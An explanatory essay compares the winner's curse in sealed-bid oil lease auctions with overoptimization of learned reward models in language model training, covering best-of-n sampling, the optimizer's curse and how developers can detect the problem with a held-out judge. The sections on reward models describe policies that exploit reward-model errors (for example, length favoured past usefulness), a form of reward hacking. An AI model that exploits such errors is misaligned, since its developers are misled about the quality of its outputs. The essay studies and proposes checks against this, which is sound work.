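# Winner's curse corrections in auctions and the overoptimization of learned rewards

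## Why the highest estimate is usually too high

The winner's curse is the loss or disappointment of an auction winner who ignores that the winning estimate was probably too high. The term comes from the oil industry, where companies bid for the right to drill under tracts of seabed without knowing what was there. Developers of language models now face a similar problem. They score a model's outputs with a second, learned model and keep or reinforce the outputs with the highest scores, which also tend to be too high. If developers select or train hard enough, the outputs can get worse while the scores keep rising, which is called overoptimization. Bidders and economists have been trying corrections for the winner's curse for half a century, and comparing the statistics of the two problems helps show which corrections might carry over.

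### The Gulf of Mexico lease sales

The US government sells offshore drilling rights by sealed bid. Each company submits one figure without seeing the others, and the highest bidder wins the lease and pays what it bid. At one Gulf of Mexico sale in the early 1960s, Atlantic Refining won almost everything it bid on. Ed Capen, who worked there as a research geophysicist, recalled in AAPG Explorer, a petroleum geologists' magazine, that the purchases squeezed the company's budget for a couple of years and that management asked the research department for a way to avoid a repeat. Bill Campbell began with an existing theory of bidding, which turned out to contain an error. After correcting it, he and a colleague, Bob Clapp, built a simulation that ran the bidding 20,000 times. Capen took over Campbell's part of the work in 1965, shortly before the company became Atlantic Richfield in a merger.

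The three engineers published their reasoning in 1971 as *Competitive Bidding in High Risk Situations*. They started from a finding by several large companies that the industry was earning less in the Gulf than it had intended. Leaving out the years before 1950, when land was cheap, the Gulf had "paid off at something less than the local credit union", they wrote, in a line the economist Richard Thaler quotes in *The Winner's Curse* (1988). They also noticed that bids varied widely. Among serious competitors for the same tract, the highest bid was commonly five to ten times the lowest, and sometimes a hundred times. At the 1969 sale on Alaska's North Slope, the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids $370 million. On 77 percent of the tracts, the winner bid at least double the runner-up.

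Capen, Clapp and Campbell concluded that the companies could overpay even if their estimators were right on average. A company tends to win the tracts it has overvalued and lose those it has undervalued, so its estimates for the tracts it wins will prove too high. *On Competitive Bidding*, a 1975 paper, formally modeled this hypothesis and found that it holds much more generally than for oil leases.

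*Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse* (Kagel, 2003) reports that many economists were skeptical because the story requires experienced firms to repeat an expensive mistake year after year. They also had a less innocent explanation, that a company publicly urging everybody to bid less may be trying to coordinate its rivals. Capen recalled that Atlantic's own research vice president recognized the publication as "legalized collusion". The statistical point holds whether or not the oil companies overpaid, which is a question about their accounts.

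### Many estimates of one object

Economists call this kind of sale a common-value auction. The object is worth the same to every bidder, but nobody knows its value when bidding. Thaler's classroom version is a jar of coins. Most real auctions mix common and personal value. In Kagel's example, a buyer may want a painting partly for pleasure, which varies from person to person, and partly for its resale value, which is the same for everyone.

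Suppose *n* companies estimate the value of one tract, and each estimate equals the true value plus an independent normal error with mean zero and standard deviation 1. Any single company's estimate is right on average, but the highest of the *n* estimates is too high on average by *m*ₙ, the expected maximum of *n* standard normal draws. For 4 companies *m*ₙ is about 1.03, for 7 it is 1.35, for 16 it is 1.77 and for 100 it is 2.51. If one standard deviation is $10 million, the most optimistic of 16 companies overestimates the tract by $17.7 million on average, even if its geology is sound. *m*ₙ grows slowly with *n*. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), a paper on best-of-n sampling, uses the classical result that *m*ₙ never exceeds √(2 log *n*) and approaches it as *n* becomes large.

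A naive bidder overlooks that winning is evidence about the tract's value. Before the sale, the company's best guess of that value may well be its own estimate. After it learns that all its rivals' estimates were lower, its best guess ought to fall, and by more when there were more rivals. Capen and colleagues remarked that a company might feel fine about beating two or three others but should feel ill about beating fifty. For the same reason, an accurate bidder seldom wins against many rivals. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, considers ten bidders, one of whom knows the value exactly. If everybody bids their estimate, that bidder wins only when the other nine all guess too low, which happens about once in 500 auctions.

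A bidder can protect itself by bidding below its own estimate of the value, which is called bid shading. Thaler separates two ways in which too little shading hurts. If the winning bid exceeds the value of the tract, the winner loses money. If the value lies between the bid and the estimate, the winner makes a smaller profit than it expected. In the example with 16 bidders, a company with the highest estimate loses 1.77 on average if it bids that estimate and 0.77 if it shades by 1. A bidder who shades by enough, and knows why, avoids both harms. Kagel complains that many theorists use "winner's curse" for the gap between the naive estimate and the value given a win, even when bidders have fully allowed for it. That gap is better called the overestimate, because it exists in every such auction, while only bidders who neglect it suffer the curse.

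### One judge of many outputs

A language model can write many answers to the same request, some better than others. People are too slow and expensive to judge them all, so developers train a reward model, which learns from human or machine judgments to score any output. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes the usual method, in which the reward model is trained on pairs of outputs to predict which of the two a person would prefer. The reward model's score is called the proxy reward, while the true reward is the quality that the developers want.

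The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-*n* sampling, which draws *n* outputs from the language model, scores each one and returns the one with the highest score. It does not change the language model. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) says that such methods suffer from the winner's curse, and compares the top-scoring output to the bidder who overpays.

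The comparison holds only up to a point, as a second example shows. Suppose the true quality of the outputs is normally distributed with mean zero and variance 1, and the reward model adds an independent error with the same distribution. The scores then have variance 2, so the highest of 16 scores is on average √2 × 1.77, or about 2.50. Quality and error contribute equally to the variation in scores, so on average half of the highest score is error, and the winning output's true quality is about 1.25.

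| Bidders or outputs (*n*) | Auction: overestimate by the top bidder | Best-of-n: score of the winner | Best-of-n: true quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.46 | 0.73 |
| 7 | 1.35 | 1.91 | 0.96 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.55 | 1.77 |

One formula gives both columns of errors. Arbuzov defines the reliability of a score, λ, as the share of its variance that comes from true quality. If the error has variance *V*, the winner's score is too high by √(*V*(1 − λ)) × *m*ₙ. In the best-of-n example, *V* is 1 and λ is one half, which gives 1.25 for 16 outputs. The auction is equivalent to best-of-n with λ equal to zero, where all the outputs are equally good and differ only in their errors, and the formula then gives 1.77.

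That is why extra competitors have such different effects in the two cases. A seventeenth company joining an auction doesn't make the tract more valuable and only increases the error of the highest estimate, whereas a seventeenth output may really be better than the first sixteen. The auction winner also pays a price that rises with its estimate, when it could have paid nothing by not bidding. Choosing an output involves no such payment. The alternative is an ordinary output, worth zero in the example, so the winning output is still an improvement at 1.25, even though its score was 2.50.

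An overestimate therefore does harm only when somebody acts on it. A developer might quote the winning scores as a measure of quality, use them to decide that a system is ready for release, or give up something good for the winner. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) studies systems in which a language model proposes changes and the system adopts those that measure well. Suppose, as the paper does, that a single proposed change has a true effect of −*e*, that the measurement has a normal error with standard deviation *e*, and that the system accepts the change only if it measures above zero. Even without rival proposals, this test selects for large positive errors, which average about 1.53*e* in the accepted cases. On average, an accepted change thus looks like an improvement of about half of *e* but does damage of *e*.

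Auctions and best-of-n sampling also differ in where the errors come from, which matters for the choice of remedy. The errors in an auction come from different companies with different geologists, so anyone who could see all the estimates could average much of the error away. In best-of-n sampling, a single reward model makes all the errors. If it overrates confident-sounding answers, it does so for all *n* outputs, and drawing more of them only raises the chance of selecting one for its confident tone.

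### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts described the one-judge problem before anyone applied it to language models. In a 2006 article in *Management Science*, James Smith and Robert Winkler named it the optimizer's curse. In their example, an executive receives estimated values for several projects and picks the one with the highest estimate. On average, the executive gets less than that estimate, even though the estimation methods are unbiased.

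If each project's estimate is right on average, the highest estimate will tend to be too high whenever errors sometimes lead the executive to choose a worse project. The executive chooses the project with the highest estimate, so that estimate is at least as high as the one for the project that is really best. Its average is therefore at least the true value of the best project, which is at least the true value of the chosen one, and strictly greater when the choice is sometimes wrong. This holds even if the errors are correlated or not normally distributed, or if some estimates are more uncertain than others.

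The disappointment is larger when the options are closer in value. Smith and Winkler simulated a choice among three projects whose estimates had errors with a standard deviation of 1. When all three are worth the same, the average disappointment is 0.85. Their *Correction to* the article (2007) fixed errors in the figures for projects of unequal value and showed that the disappointment shrinks more slowly than first reported. With a gap of one standard deviation between the projects' true values, it is 0.54, rather than the 0.22 given in the article; with a gap of two it is 0.21, and with a gap of three 0.07. At a gap of one, the executive picks the best project 73 percent of the time. A selection procedure can therefore choose well and still greatly overestimate the value of its choice. *The optimizer's curse*, by the statistician Andrew Gelman (2026), likewise describes the problem as overly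 optimistic estimates rather than bad decisions.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to weigh each estimate against what one would have expected beforehand. The analyst writes down a prior distribution for the true values, describes how accurate the estimates are, and uses Bayes' rule to work out the expected true value of each option given all the estimates. The executive then chooses the option with the highest adjusted value. The raw estimates are unbiased in the sense that they average out to the true values when those are held fixed, whereas the adjusted values equal the average of the true values given the estimates. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an essay on the article, leaves this distinction mostly to its commenters. Because the executive's choice depends only on the estimates, which the adjustment already takes into account, choosing the highest adjusted value adds no bias.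 The average disappointment is therefore zero, provided that the prior and the description of the errors are correct.

In the normal example, the adjustment multiplies each score by λ. A score of 2.50 becomes 1.25, which is the winner's expected quality. Because every score shrinks by the same factor, the ranking does not change, and the system returns the same output as before with a more accurate estimate of its quality. A perfect judge would have picked an output of quality 1.77 from the 16, and shrinking the scores cannot recover the difference of 0.52.

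The adjustment can change which option is chosen when some estimates are less certain than others. One commenter on the essay imagined ten boxes of gold coins with an estimate printed on each. One box says 50, with hardly any error. The other nine have large errors, and the highest of them says 60. The commenter had put 45 coins in each of the nine and set the errors by rolling dice, so the box marked 60 is a worse pick than the box marked 50. Machine-learning researchers use a rougher version of the same idea, called pessimism, in which they lower each score by an amount that grows with its uncertainty. Both corrections require knowing how uncertain each estimate is. Several readers objected that the essay gives no source for the prior, and the objection has some merit for a reward model that scores text unlike anything in its training data.

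### Disappointment and decline

Disappointment means that the selected output is worth less than its score, while decline means that it is worth less than the output a milder selection would have picked. Normally distributed error causes disappointment but cannot cause decline. In the table, the winner's true quality rises from 0.73 to 1.77 as *n* goes from 4 to 100, and it never falls at larger *n*. This holds even when the judge is poor. If the error has nine times the variance of the quality, the best of 100 outputs scores 7.9 and is worth only 0.8, but that is still more than the best of 16, which is worth about 0.56.

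Yet decline does happen, and researchers have produced it with both best-of-n and policy optimization. In policy optimization, developers train the language model, called the policy, so that its outputs score higher on the reward model. Training can change the policy a lot, so they track the change with the KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. If *P* is the new distribution of outputs and *Q* the original one, the divergence equals the sum over all outputs *x* of *P*(*x*) log(*P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*)). It is zero when the two are identical and grows as the new policy favors outputs that the original seldom produced. Best-of-n also changes the distribution, although it involves no training, and Gao and colleagues compute its divergence as log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is 1.8 for 16 outputs and 3.6 for 100.

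Gao and colleagues needed a true reward that they could measure easily, so they used a large reward model in place of human judgment and called its score the gold reward. They trained smaller reward models on its scores and optimized against those. Under both methods, the gold reward first rose and then fell with further optimization. They also worked through the normal example and showed that if independent normal noise were the only source of error, the gold reward would keep rising with the proxy, so such noise alone can't explain the fall.

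Suppose we rank all the outputs a model might give to a prompt by score, from *u* = 0 at the bottom to *u* = 1 at the top, and let *Q*(*u*) now stand for the average true quality of the outputs at rank *u*. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, write the average true quality of best-of-n as the integral of *Q*(*u*) · *n* · *u*ⁿ⁻¹ from 0 to 1. The weight *n* · *u*ⁿ⁻¹ concentrates near the top as *n* grows, and with 64 outputs about half of it lies above the 99th percentile. The average true quality of best-of-n can therefore decline as *n* grows only if *Q* falls somewhere, meaning that outputs with higher scores are on average worse than outputs a little below them. A reward model can have this defect in the top one percent of outputs and still pass any test that averages over all ranks.

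One reason the curve bends is that the errors can have heavier tails than the quality, meaning that enormous errors are much more common than enormous merit. A very high score then most likely comes from a single huge error and is almost no evidence of the output's quality. Gui and colleagues show that when quality has an upper limit and the errors are independent of quality, best-of-n keeps improving toward that limit if the errors are normal. With Laplace errors, whose extremes thin out more slowly, it reaches a plateau. With even heavier tails, the true quality eventually falls back to the average of an unselected output. It does not fall below that average, so heavy tails by themselves make selection useless but not harmful.

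Errors concentrated among the top scorers can do more damage, even when they are normally distributed. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct. Correct answers get scores with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, while incorrect answers get scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, because the reward model is less consistent about them. In a random pair of one correct and one incorrect answer, the reward model prefers the correct one 67 percent of the time. Best-of-two therefore returns a correct answer 59 percent of the time, up from 50 percent for a single draw. But only half of the answers that score above 2 are correct, and only about one in eighteen of those that score above 4. A system that draws enough answers will nearly always return a wrong one. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) treats best-of-n in general as a contest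 between the highest-scoring correct and incorrect answers. Gui and colleagues prove the corresponding result for graded quality, that selection can end up worse than random choice if the errors are largest for poor outputs.

The highest estimate can be too high even without randomness, because optimization tends to select options whose value the model overestimates. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026), which uses "winner's curse" to mean the size of the overestimate, constructs a noiseless model that is accurate on average over its data. The model recommends the treatment at the very end of the range, where it predicts a high outcome but the real outcome is zero. Gao and colleagues suspect something similar in their experiments. They give the example of a reward model that has learned from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and that keeps rewarding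 length after extra length has stopped helping.

For current reward models, this second route looks more likely. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, examined the score distributions of two open reward models and found them mostly consistent with light tails, which suggests, but does not establish, that the errors are light-tailed too. They also thought the errors were probably not independent of quality, as the reassuring results require them to be. It is less clear how often the trouble appears in practice. Gui and colleagues tested reward models on real answers to mathematics, science, coding and instruction-following tasks, with up to 32 answers per prompt. They found few models whose top-scoring answers were worse than average, and every case was in code generation.

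## How economists checked whether winning bidders overpaid

Capen, Clapp and Campbell based their argument on the disappointing returns that oil companies had found in their own accounts. To check it independently, economists needed to know what each tract turned out to be worth, what the winner paid and what the losers offered. Few markets provide all of this information, but offshore leasing does. The government announces every bid and bidder when it opens the envelopes. The winner has five years to start drilling, and the Department of the Interior records its wells and what they produce. Companies almost never resold a lease, and a barrel of oil fetches much the same price whoever pumps it, so economists could also use the production record to estimate roughly what the losers would have earned.

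Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau (1987), in *Information, Returns, and Bidding Behavior in OCS Auctions*, used this record to examine the 1,200 leases sold off Louisiana and Texas from 1954 to 1969, which drew 4,050 bids. (OCS stands for Outer Continental Shelf, the federal seabed beyond state waters.)

### Putting a value on a tract

The three economists started from each tract's yearly output of oil and gas through 1980. If a tract was still producing then, they assumed that its output fell by 25 percent a year from its peak and stopped 15 years after the peak. They multiplied the output by the price in the year of the sale, adjusted for inflation, and discounted the revenue back to the sale date at 5 percent a year. They took drilling costs from an annual industry survey, which gave the cost per foot of wells by depth, region and year. The government takes a sixth of the revenue as a royalty,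 so a tract with discounted revenue *R* and discounted drilling cost *C* earns the company a gross profit of (5/6)*R* − *C*. Subtracting the winning bid gives the net profit. A tract with revenue of $12 million and drilling costs of $4 million would have a gross profit of $6 million, so a company that had bid $5 million for it would have made $1 million.

Two of these choices matter to anyone copying the method. The first is valuing the oil at its price at the time of the lease sale. Oil prices had barely moved in real terms since 1950, and a bidder in 1960 had good reason to expect them to stay steady. But Thaler notes that crude rose from $3 to $35 a barrel between 1970 and 1981. Valuing the oil at the price it later sold for would have credited bidders with foresight when they had only been lucky. The second is keeping the tracts that nobody drilled, which made up 27 percent of the leases.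 Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau assigned them a gross profit of zero, so the winner's whole bid counted as a loss. Dropping them would have left only the tracts that still seemed promising after the sale.

The calculation leaves out taxes, overheads and the cost of surveys before the sale, so it somewhat overstates profits. The authors expected the missing costs to be similar from tract to tract, which makes comparisons between companies more reliable than the estimate of overall profits.

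Estimates of the average profit depend heavily on the method. Thaler reports an earlier study by Walter Mead, Asbjorn Moseidjord and Philip Sorensen of 1,223 Gulf leases from the same years, which found an average loss of $192,128 per lease. Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau found an average profit of $1.63 million, in 1972 dollars. The two groups found similar shares of unproductive leases, 62 percent in the earlier study and 61 percent in the later one, but they valued oil that arrived years after the sale differently. Mead's group discounted at 12.5 percent without adjusting prices for inflation, while the later group used constant prices and a real rate of 5 percent. Whether the industry as a whole lost money in the Gulf therefore depends on what return it should have earned. Using other discount rates did not change the ranking of companies much.

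### The tracts a company won and the tracts it wanted

For their first test, Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau calculated what each company would have earned if it had won every tract it bid on, at the price it had offered. The average across all companies was $3.76 million per bid, compared with $1.63 million per tract actually won. The average bid was $2.26 million.

The gap is in the direction that Capen and colleagues predicted, but it does not show that bidders made a mistake. Part of it arises because the losers on any given tract bid less than the winner, so each would have made more money at its own price. Valuable tracts also attract more bidders, so they count more often in an average over bids. Even without these two effects, bidders who allowed perfectly for the overestimate would still do worse on the tracts they won than on the tracts they bid for.

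The signs of the two figures are more informative than the difference between them. If a company's estimates are right on average and it bids below them, it should make money over all the tracts it bid on. When that figure is negative, the estimates were too high even before selection. When it is positive but the company lost money on the tracts it won, the loss came from selection, because the company either shaded its bids too little or had bad luck. The table gives the results for seven of the 18 companies and groups in the study, with the outcome of the second test in the last column.

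| Company | Tracts won | Profit per tract won ($ million) | Profit per bid, had it won them all ($ million) | Best multiple of its bids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shell | 164 | 3.25 | 5.09 | 0.85 |
| Gulf | 64 | 4.52 | 4.64 | 0.75 |
| Standard Oil of California | 125 | 1.57 | 5.76 | 0.30 |
| Standard Oil of New Jersey | 94 | 3.63 | 2.78 | 0.90 |
| Forest | 57 | −0.17 | 3.81 | 1.10 |
| Phillips | 33 | −2.76 | 2.56 | 0.00 |
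| Texaco | 44 | −8.50 | −1.18 | 0.15 |

Texaco is the only company with a loss in both columns. The tracts it bid on had a positive gross profit on average, but it greatly overestimated their value. The bids of Forest and Phillips look sound across all the tracts they bid on, but not across the tracts they won. Standard Oil of New Jersey did better on its wins than on its bids in general, which could be due to chance because the sample is only a few dozen tracts.

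All these figures combine wildcat tracts, where nobody had drilled nearby, with drainage tracts, which lie next to a known deposit and were much more profitable. On the 1,056 wildcat tracts alone, the average profit was about $1.2 million.

### Rescaling one company's bids

A company can make money and still pay too much. To check for this, Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau multiplied all of one company's bids by the same number, θ, and left rivals' bids unchanged. For each tract, they checked whether the rescaled bid would have matched or beaten the best rival bid, or the government's minimum if there was no rival. If so, they added the tract's gross profit minus the rescaled bid to the company's total. They repeated this for values of θ up to 2, in steps of 0.05, and noted which value gave the highest total.

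If companies bid a constant fraction of their estimates, and had chosen the fraction that maximizes expected profit given what their rivals do, the best θ, the multiple of a company's actual bids that would have earned it the most, should be close to 1. It was below 1 for 12 of the 18 companies, and the median was 0.80. (Thaler's summary of the study gives the median as 0.68, which does not match the published figures.) Shell's bids were nearly right, since its best θ of 0.85 would have raised its total profit only from $533 million to $557 million. Gulf's best θ was 0.75, which would have raised its profit from $290 million to $373 million. Standard Oil of California's was 0.30, which would have raised its profit from $196 million to $358 million. Texaco's was 0.15, and even that would have earned it essentially nothing.

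The second test also distinguishes Forest from Phillips, which look alike in the first. Forest's bids were close to their best level, and the authors suspected it had been unlucky. Phillips would not have made a profit at any multiple of its bids, so its best policy in hindsight was not to bid.

The authors wrote that where the multiple was low, some companies may have overvalued the tracts or failed to allow fully for the winner's curse, but they also considered other explanations. In a few cases, the best θ was somewhat sensitive to the results on one or two tracts. Risk aversion is another possible explanation, though a doubtful one for oil. It can raise bids in auctions where each bidder knows exactly what the object is worth to it, because cautious bidders offer more to avoid losing. But the authors estimated that at least 60 percent of wildcat tracts were worth less than nothing, and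 a company that dislikes risk may well bid less when a loss is that likely. The calculation also assumes that all companies would have drilled a given tract at similar cost. The authors had some support for this, because companies found oil or gas at similar rates on the tracts they drilled.

The search for the best multiple is also subject to the winner's curse, because it picks the multiple with the highest total profit out of about forty, all tested on the same limited set of tracts. That multiple will nearly always look better than the one the company used, even if the company bid perfectly, because the search favors whatever happened to work on those tracts. Shell's extra $24 million is less than 5 percent of its profit and may be due entirely to this effect. The effect seems less likely to explain the result for Standard Oil of California, whose profit would have risen by more than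 80 percent. An auditor with enough data can avoid the problem by choosing the multiple on some of the tracts and measuring the profit on the others.

### Testing the bids against equilibrium

Sixteen years later, two of the three economists and a new colleague studied Gulf auctions again, using a stricter standard. Hendricks, Pinkse and Porter (2003), in *Empirical Implications of Equilibrium Bidding in First-Price, Symmetric, Common Value Auctions*, studied only wildcat tracts, where all bidders rely on seismic surveys and none has inside knowledge from a neighboring tract. Their sample covers 1,260 tracts that received bids from 1954 to 1970, with production followed through 1991. They tested the bids of the 12 most active companies and consortia, about 80 percent of the total.

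They also measured competition differently. A company that surveyed an area and then decided against a tract left no bid on it, but its rivals had to consider it when choosing their own bids. The authors therefore counted how many of the 12 had bid on the tract or on tracts close by. This gave them 501 tracts with up to six potential bidders and 752 with seven or more.

They first compared the average value of all the tracts that received a bid of a given size with the average value of the tracts that such a bid won. At a bid of $1 million, the difference was around $5 million on the more competitive tracts and around $2 million on the less competitive ones, in 1982 dollars. Hendricks and colleagues call this difference the winner's curse, in the sense that Kagel objects to. The 12 companies as a group had allowed for it, at least roughly, since at every level of bid the tracts they won were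 worth more on average than they paid. Texaco was again an exception, because the tracts it bid on were worth less on average than its bids, whether it won them or not.

Averaged over all the sales, a tract was worth $4.3 million more than the winning bid. But each bidder had typically spent several hundred thousand dollars per tract on surveys and engineers, and its earnings from the tracts it won also had to cover what it spent on the tracts it lost. The authors thought the profits were about what one would expect if companies kept entering until bidding was barely worthwhile.

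The equilibrium test goes further than asking whether bidders made money. In an equilibrium, no company can raise its expected profit by changing its bid while the others keep to their strategies. Suppose that a company bids *b* and considers offering slightly more. The increase costs it money whenever it would have won anyway, which happens with probability *G*. It helps only when the best rival bid is almost exactly *b*, because only then does the increase turn a loss into a win. Let *g* be the rate at which the chance of winning goes up with each extra dollar, and let *V* be the average value of a tract when the company's bid and the best rival bid are both *b*. At the best bid, the gain *g*(*V* − *b*) equals the cost *G*, which means that

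*V* = *b* + *G*/*g*.

For example, suppose a bid of $2 million wins half the time, and bidding another $100,000 would raise the chance of winning by 2.5 percentage points. Then *G*/*g* is $2 million, and the bid makes sense only if tracts with such a close contest are worth $4 million on average. The formula is useful because economists can calculate the right-hand side from the bids alone and the left-hand side from what the tracts produced. If the two sides differ, the bidding was not in equilibrium.

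The more competitive tracts were worth about what the bids implied over the middle range of bids, with some signs of a mismatch below $500,000 and above $10 million. The less competitive tracts were worth about what the bids implied for bids near $1 million. At higher bids, they were worth less than the bids implied, and the authors concluded that companies had overestimated their value and bid too much.

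The authors then tested a model of bidders who understand their chances of winning but ignore what they would learn from winning. Such a bidder would value a tract at the average value of all the tracts on which it made a similar bid, without allowing for how its rivals had judged them. The authors put that average on the left-hand side of the equation and rejected the model for both groups of tracts. This is the best evidence that the large oil companies were not naive in the way Capen and colleagues had feared.

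Unlike the simpler profit tests, the equilibrium test is unreliable if the companies knew things about individual tracts that the economists did not, because the two averages it compares can then differ even when every bid was right. The test also assumes that a tract was worth about the same to every company. Other economists have analyzed the same sales as if each company had its own private value for a tract. Hendricks and colleagues calculated that this would imply profits of about $20 million per tract for the winners. That is hard to believe, because a survey cost far less and such profits should have drawn in many more bidders.

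### How the two studies fit together

The earlier study gives the impression that most companies bid too much, and the later one that they bid about right. The two studies covered largely the same sales, and their results differ less than their conclusions.

The 1987 study compared how each company did with the best it could have done in hindsight. The 2003 study pooled the 12 largest bidders and checked whether the typical bid fitted the theory. A pooled average can look sensible even when one company in the pool loses hundreds of millions of dollars, and Texaco did badly in both studies. The 1987 study also had to measure competition by the number of bids submitted, so it could not fully explain the losses on tracts that drew the most bids. This was one reason for counting potential bidders in the later study.

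The later study gives better evidence on whether companies understood the problem, because it tests directly whether bidders ignored it and finds that they did not. But its summary, that bidding was "largely consistent with equilibrium", slightly overstates the result, since the test failed at higher bids on the less competitive tracts, which were 40 percent of the sample. Most of the big companies seem to have known that the tracts they won would turn out worse than their geologists expected. Several misjudged by how much, and at least one had a problem with its estimates that reasoning about rivals would not have fixed. These faults need different remedies, so it helps to check each bidder separately as well as the average.

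### The sceptics

The economists who doubted the engineers' story thought it conflicted with the assumption that bidders are rational. In a survey of auction theory that Thaler quotes, Preston McAfee and John McMillan objected that such claims come close to saying that auction results repeatedly surprise bidders, which should not happen to rational people. Thaler answered that economists assume rationality but have not demonstrated it. He also remarked that theorists tend to struggle with a problem for months and then assume that everyone in the model has already solved it.

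Earlier papers had argued that winners would lose money even when all bidders followed reasonable strategies. *In search of the winner's curse* (Cox and Isaac, 1984) showed that this is wrong if the strategies are optimal. An optimal bidder never suffers from the curse when the seller announces only the winning bid, and does not suffer from it on average when the seller announces all the bids. The results differ presumably because a winner who sees all the bids may learn that its rivals were even more pessimistic than it had assumed. In offshore lease sales the seller announces all the bids, so an individual winner can have a bad surprise without having made a mistake.

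K. C. Brown published a comment on the article in 1986, and Cox and Isaac replied in the same journal that year. They said that if the curse does occur, bidders are not using optimal strategies. Cox and Isaac's theorem does not establish whether the oil companies were using optimal strategies, which only the bids and production records can settle.

The suspicion that the engineers published to coordinate lower bids is harder to dismiss, because an honest warning would have looked the same. Thaler explains why even an honest company would want to issue one. If a company discovers that everybody overbids and lowers only its own bids, it will win almost nothing. It could sell its rivals' shares short, but that is dangerous because the price of oil can soar. It makes more sense to explain the mistake to its rivals and hope they believe it, as the three engineers did.

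The engineers' motive doesn't affect the evidence above, because all the bids in these two studies were made before their article appeared in 1971, so companies could not have used it to coordinate them. If companies had agreed earlier to hold bids down, each could have profited by bidding more, and the best multiples in the rescaling test would have been above 1. Most were below 1. Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau took this as a sign of little collusion in bidding, although they could not rule out an arrangement in which companies took turns.

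Kagel thinks a winner's curse is extremely hard to establish from field data, because the records are unreliable and there is often another explanation for high bids. The lease sales support this view to some extent, since they are about as good as field data get, and whether the industry made or lost money on average still depends on the discount rate. Kagel and others therefore turned to laboratory auctions, where the experimenter knows exactly what the object is worth.

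### Books, takeovers, ballplayers and condominiums

Outside the oil industry the evidence is mostly weaker, usually because nobody can measure the value of what was sold.

The claim about book publishing comes from John Dessauer, who wrote in 1981 that most books whose rights publishers had bought at auction were not earning back their advances. He gave no profit figures in the passage that Thaler quotes, and Thaler points out that the statement could be true without any winner's curse. Book sales are very uneven, so one bestseller may pay for a dozen failures. Returns on oil leases are also uneven, and only 22 percent of the leases that Mead and his colleagues studied made a profit. Economists checking for overpayment therefore have to look at the average result rather than the share of winning bids with disappointing results.

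Richard Roll proposed in 1986 that buyers in company takeovers overpay out of hubris. He argued that a buyer makes an offer only when it values the target above the market price, so if the market price is about right, the buyer's valuation is an error. The stock prices he reviewed are consistent with this, since shareholders of the target gain a lot when the deal is announced, while those of the buyer gain little or nothing. But Roll concluded only that the available results gave no convincing evidence against the idea, and a buyer that gains nothing may just have faced strong competition for the target.

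Baseball has much better records. After the mid-1970s, players whose contracts had run out could sell their services to the highest bidder, and James Cassing and Richard Douglas concluded in 1980 that teams had paid these free agents 20 percent more than the players brought in. Among later studies, one put the overpayment as high as 40 percent in the late 1980s, and three others found that salaries roughly matched what the players were worth.

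In *The Existence and Persistence of a Winner's Curse*, Burger and Walters (2006) re-examined early free-agent contracts using better measures of performance. One example was Pete Rose, whom the Philadelphia Phillies signed in 1979 for $806,250 a year. Cassing and Douglas had valued him at $411,698 a year based on his career slugging average, which mainly reflects power hitting and so missed many of the things Rose did well. Burger and Walters estimated that he added 5.5 wins a season over the life of the contract, and that these were worth $1.11 million a year to a team in a city of that size. By that estimate, the contract was a bargain rather than an overpayment of nearly 100 percent. They also found sizable positive returns for the early free agents as a group.

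Most of the apparent curse thus came from a poor measure of value. But Burger and Walters also found that teams in the late 1970s did not properly adjust their bids for players with erratic records. Such players are harder to value, so the highest of several offers is likely to be further above a player's true value, and teams should shade their bids more. A larger sample from the late 1990s showed that teams were still overpaying for inconsistent players. Bidders can therefore earn a healthy return on average and still overpay where value is most uncertain.

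Ashenfelter and Genesove (1992), in *Testing for Price Anomalies in Real Estate Auctions*, avoided the problem of measuring value by comparing the prices of identical condominiums. They studied an auction with 2,348 registered bidders. Every unit sold, but 40 percent of the sales later fell through, which the bidders at the auction did not know. The seller then sold units in face-to-face negotiations for 13 percent less than identical ones had fetched at the auction. The discount was largest for units that had been auctioned early. The negotiated price does not measure value directly, and it may have been a little low if buyers had heard about the failed sales. Still, the difference is substantial, and Ashenfelter and Genesove thought that uninformed bidders had probably fallen for a winner's curse, to the seller's considerable profit.

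## How to check whether a learned reward is being overoptimized

Economists could check the oil companies' bids because the government recorded what each tract later produced. Language model outputs have no such record, so developers have to create one. They choose a better judge than the reward model and don't use it for selection or training. They then select or train harder against the reward model in steps, and check whether the judge's scores keep rising along with the proxy reward.

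### Running the check

The better judge may be a group of people, a set of tests with known answers or a larger model, as long as it plays no part in the selection or training. To check best-of-n, a developer draws many outputs for each of a few hundred prompts and scores them with both the proxy and the better judge. The same large batch can be used to estimate the result for every smaller *n*. Suppose we rank a batch of *N* outputs by proxy reward, from 1 at the bottom to *N* at the top. In a random subset of *n* of them, the output at rank *i* has the highest proxy reward with probability C(*i* − 1, *n* − 1)/C(*N*, *n*), where C(*x*, *y*) is the number of ways to choose *y* things from *x*. Multiplying each of the better judge's scores by this probability and adding the results gives the average true reward of best-of-n. With four outputs and *n* = 2, the weights from the bottom up are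 0, 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. Gao and colleagues used an estimator of this kind because it is less noisy than repeated sampling.

For policy optimization, the developer saves copies of the policy during training, draws outputs from each copy on the same prompts, and scores them in the same way. The untrained model should be the first point on the curve. For best-of-*n*, the formula given earlier converts *n* to a KL divergence. For a trained policy, the developer can estimate the divergence by averaging log *P*(*x*) − log *Q*(*x*) over that policy's outputs, since a language model assigns a probability to every output.

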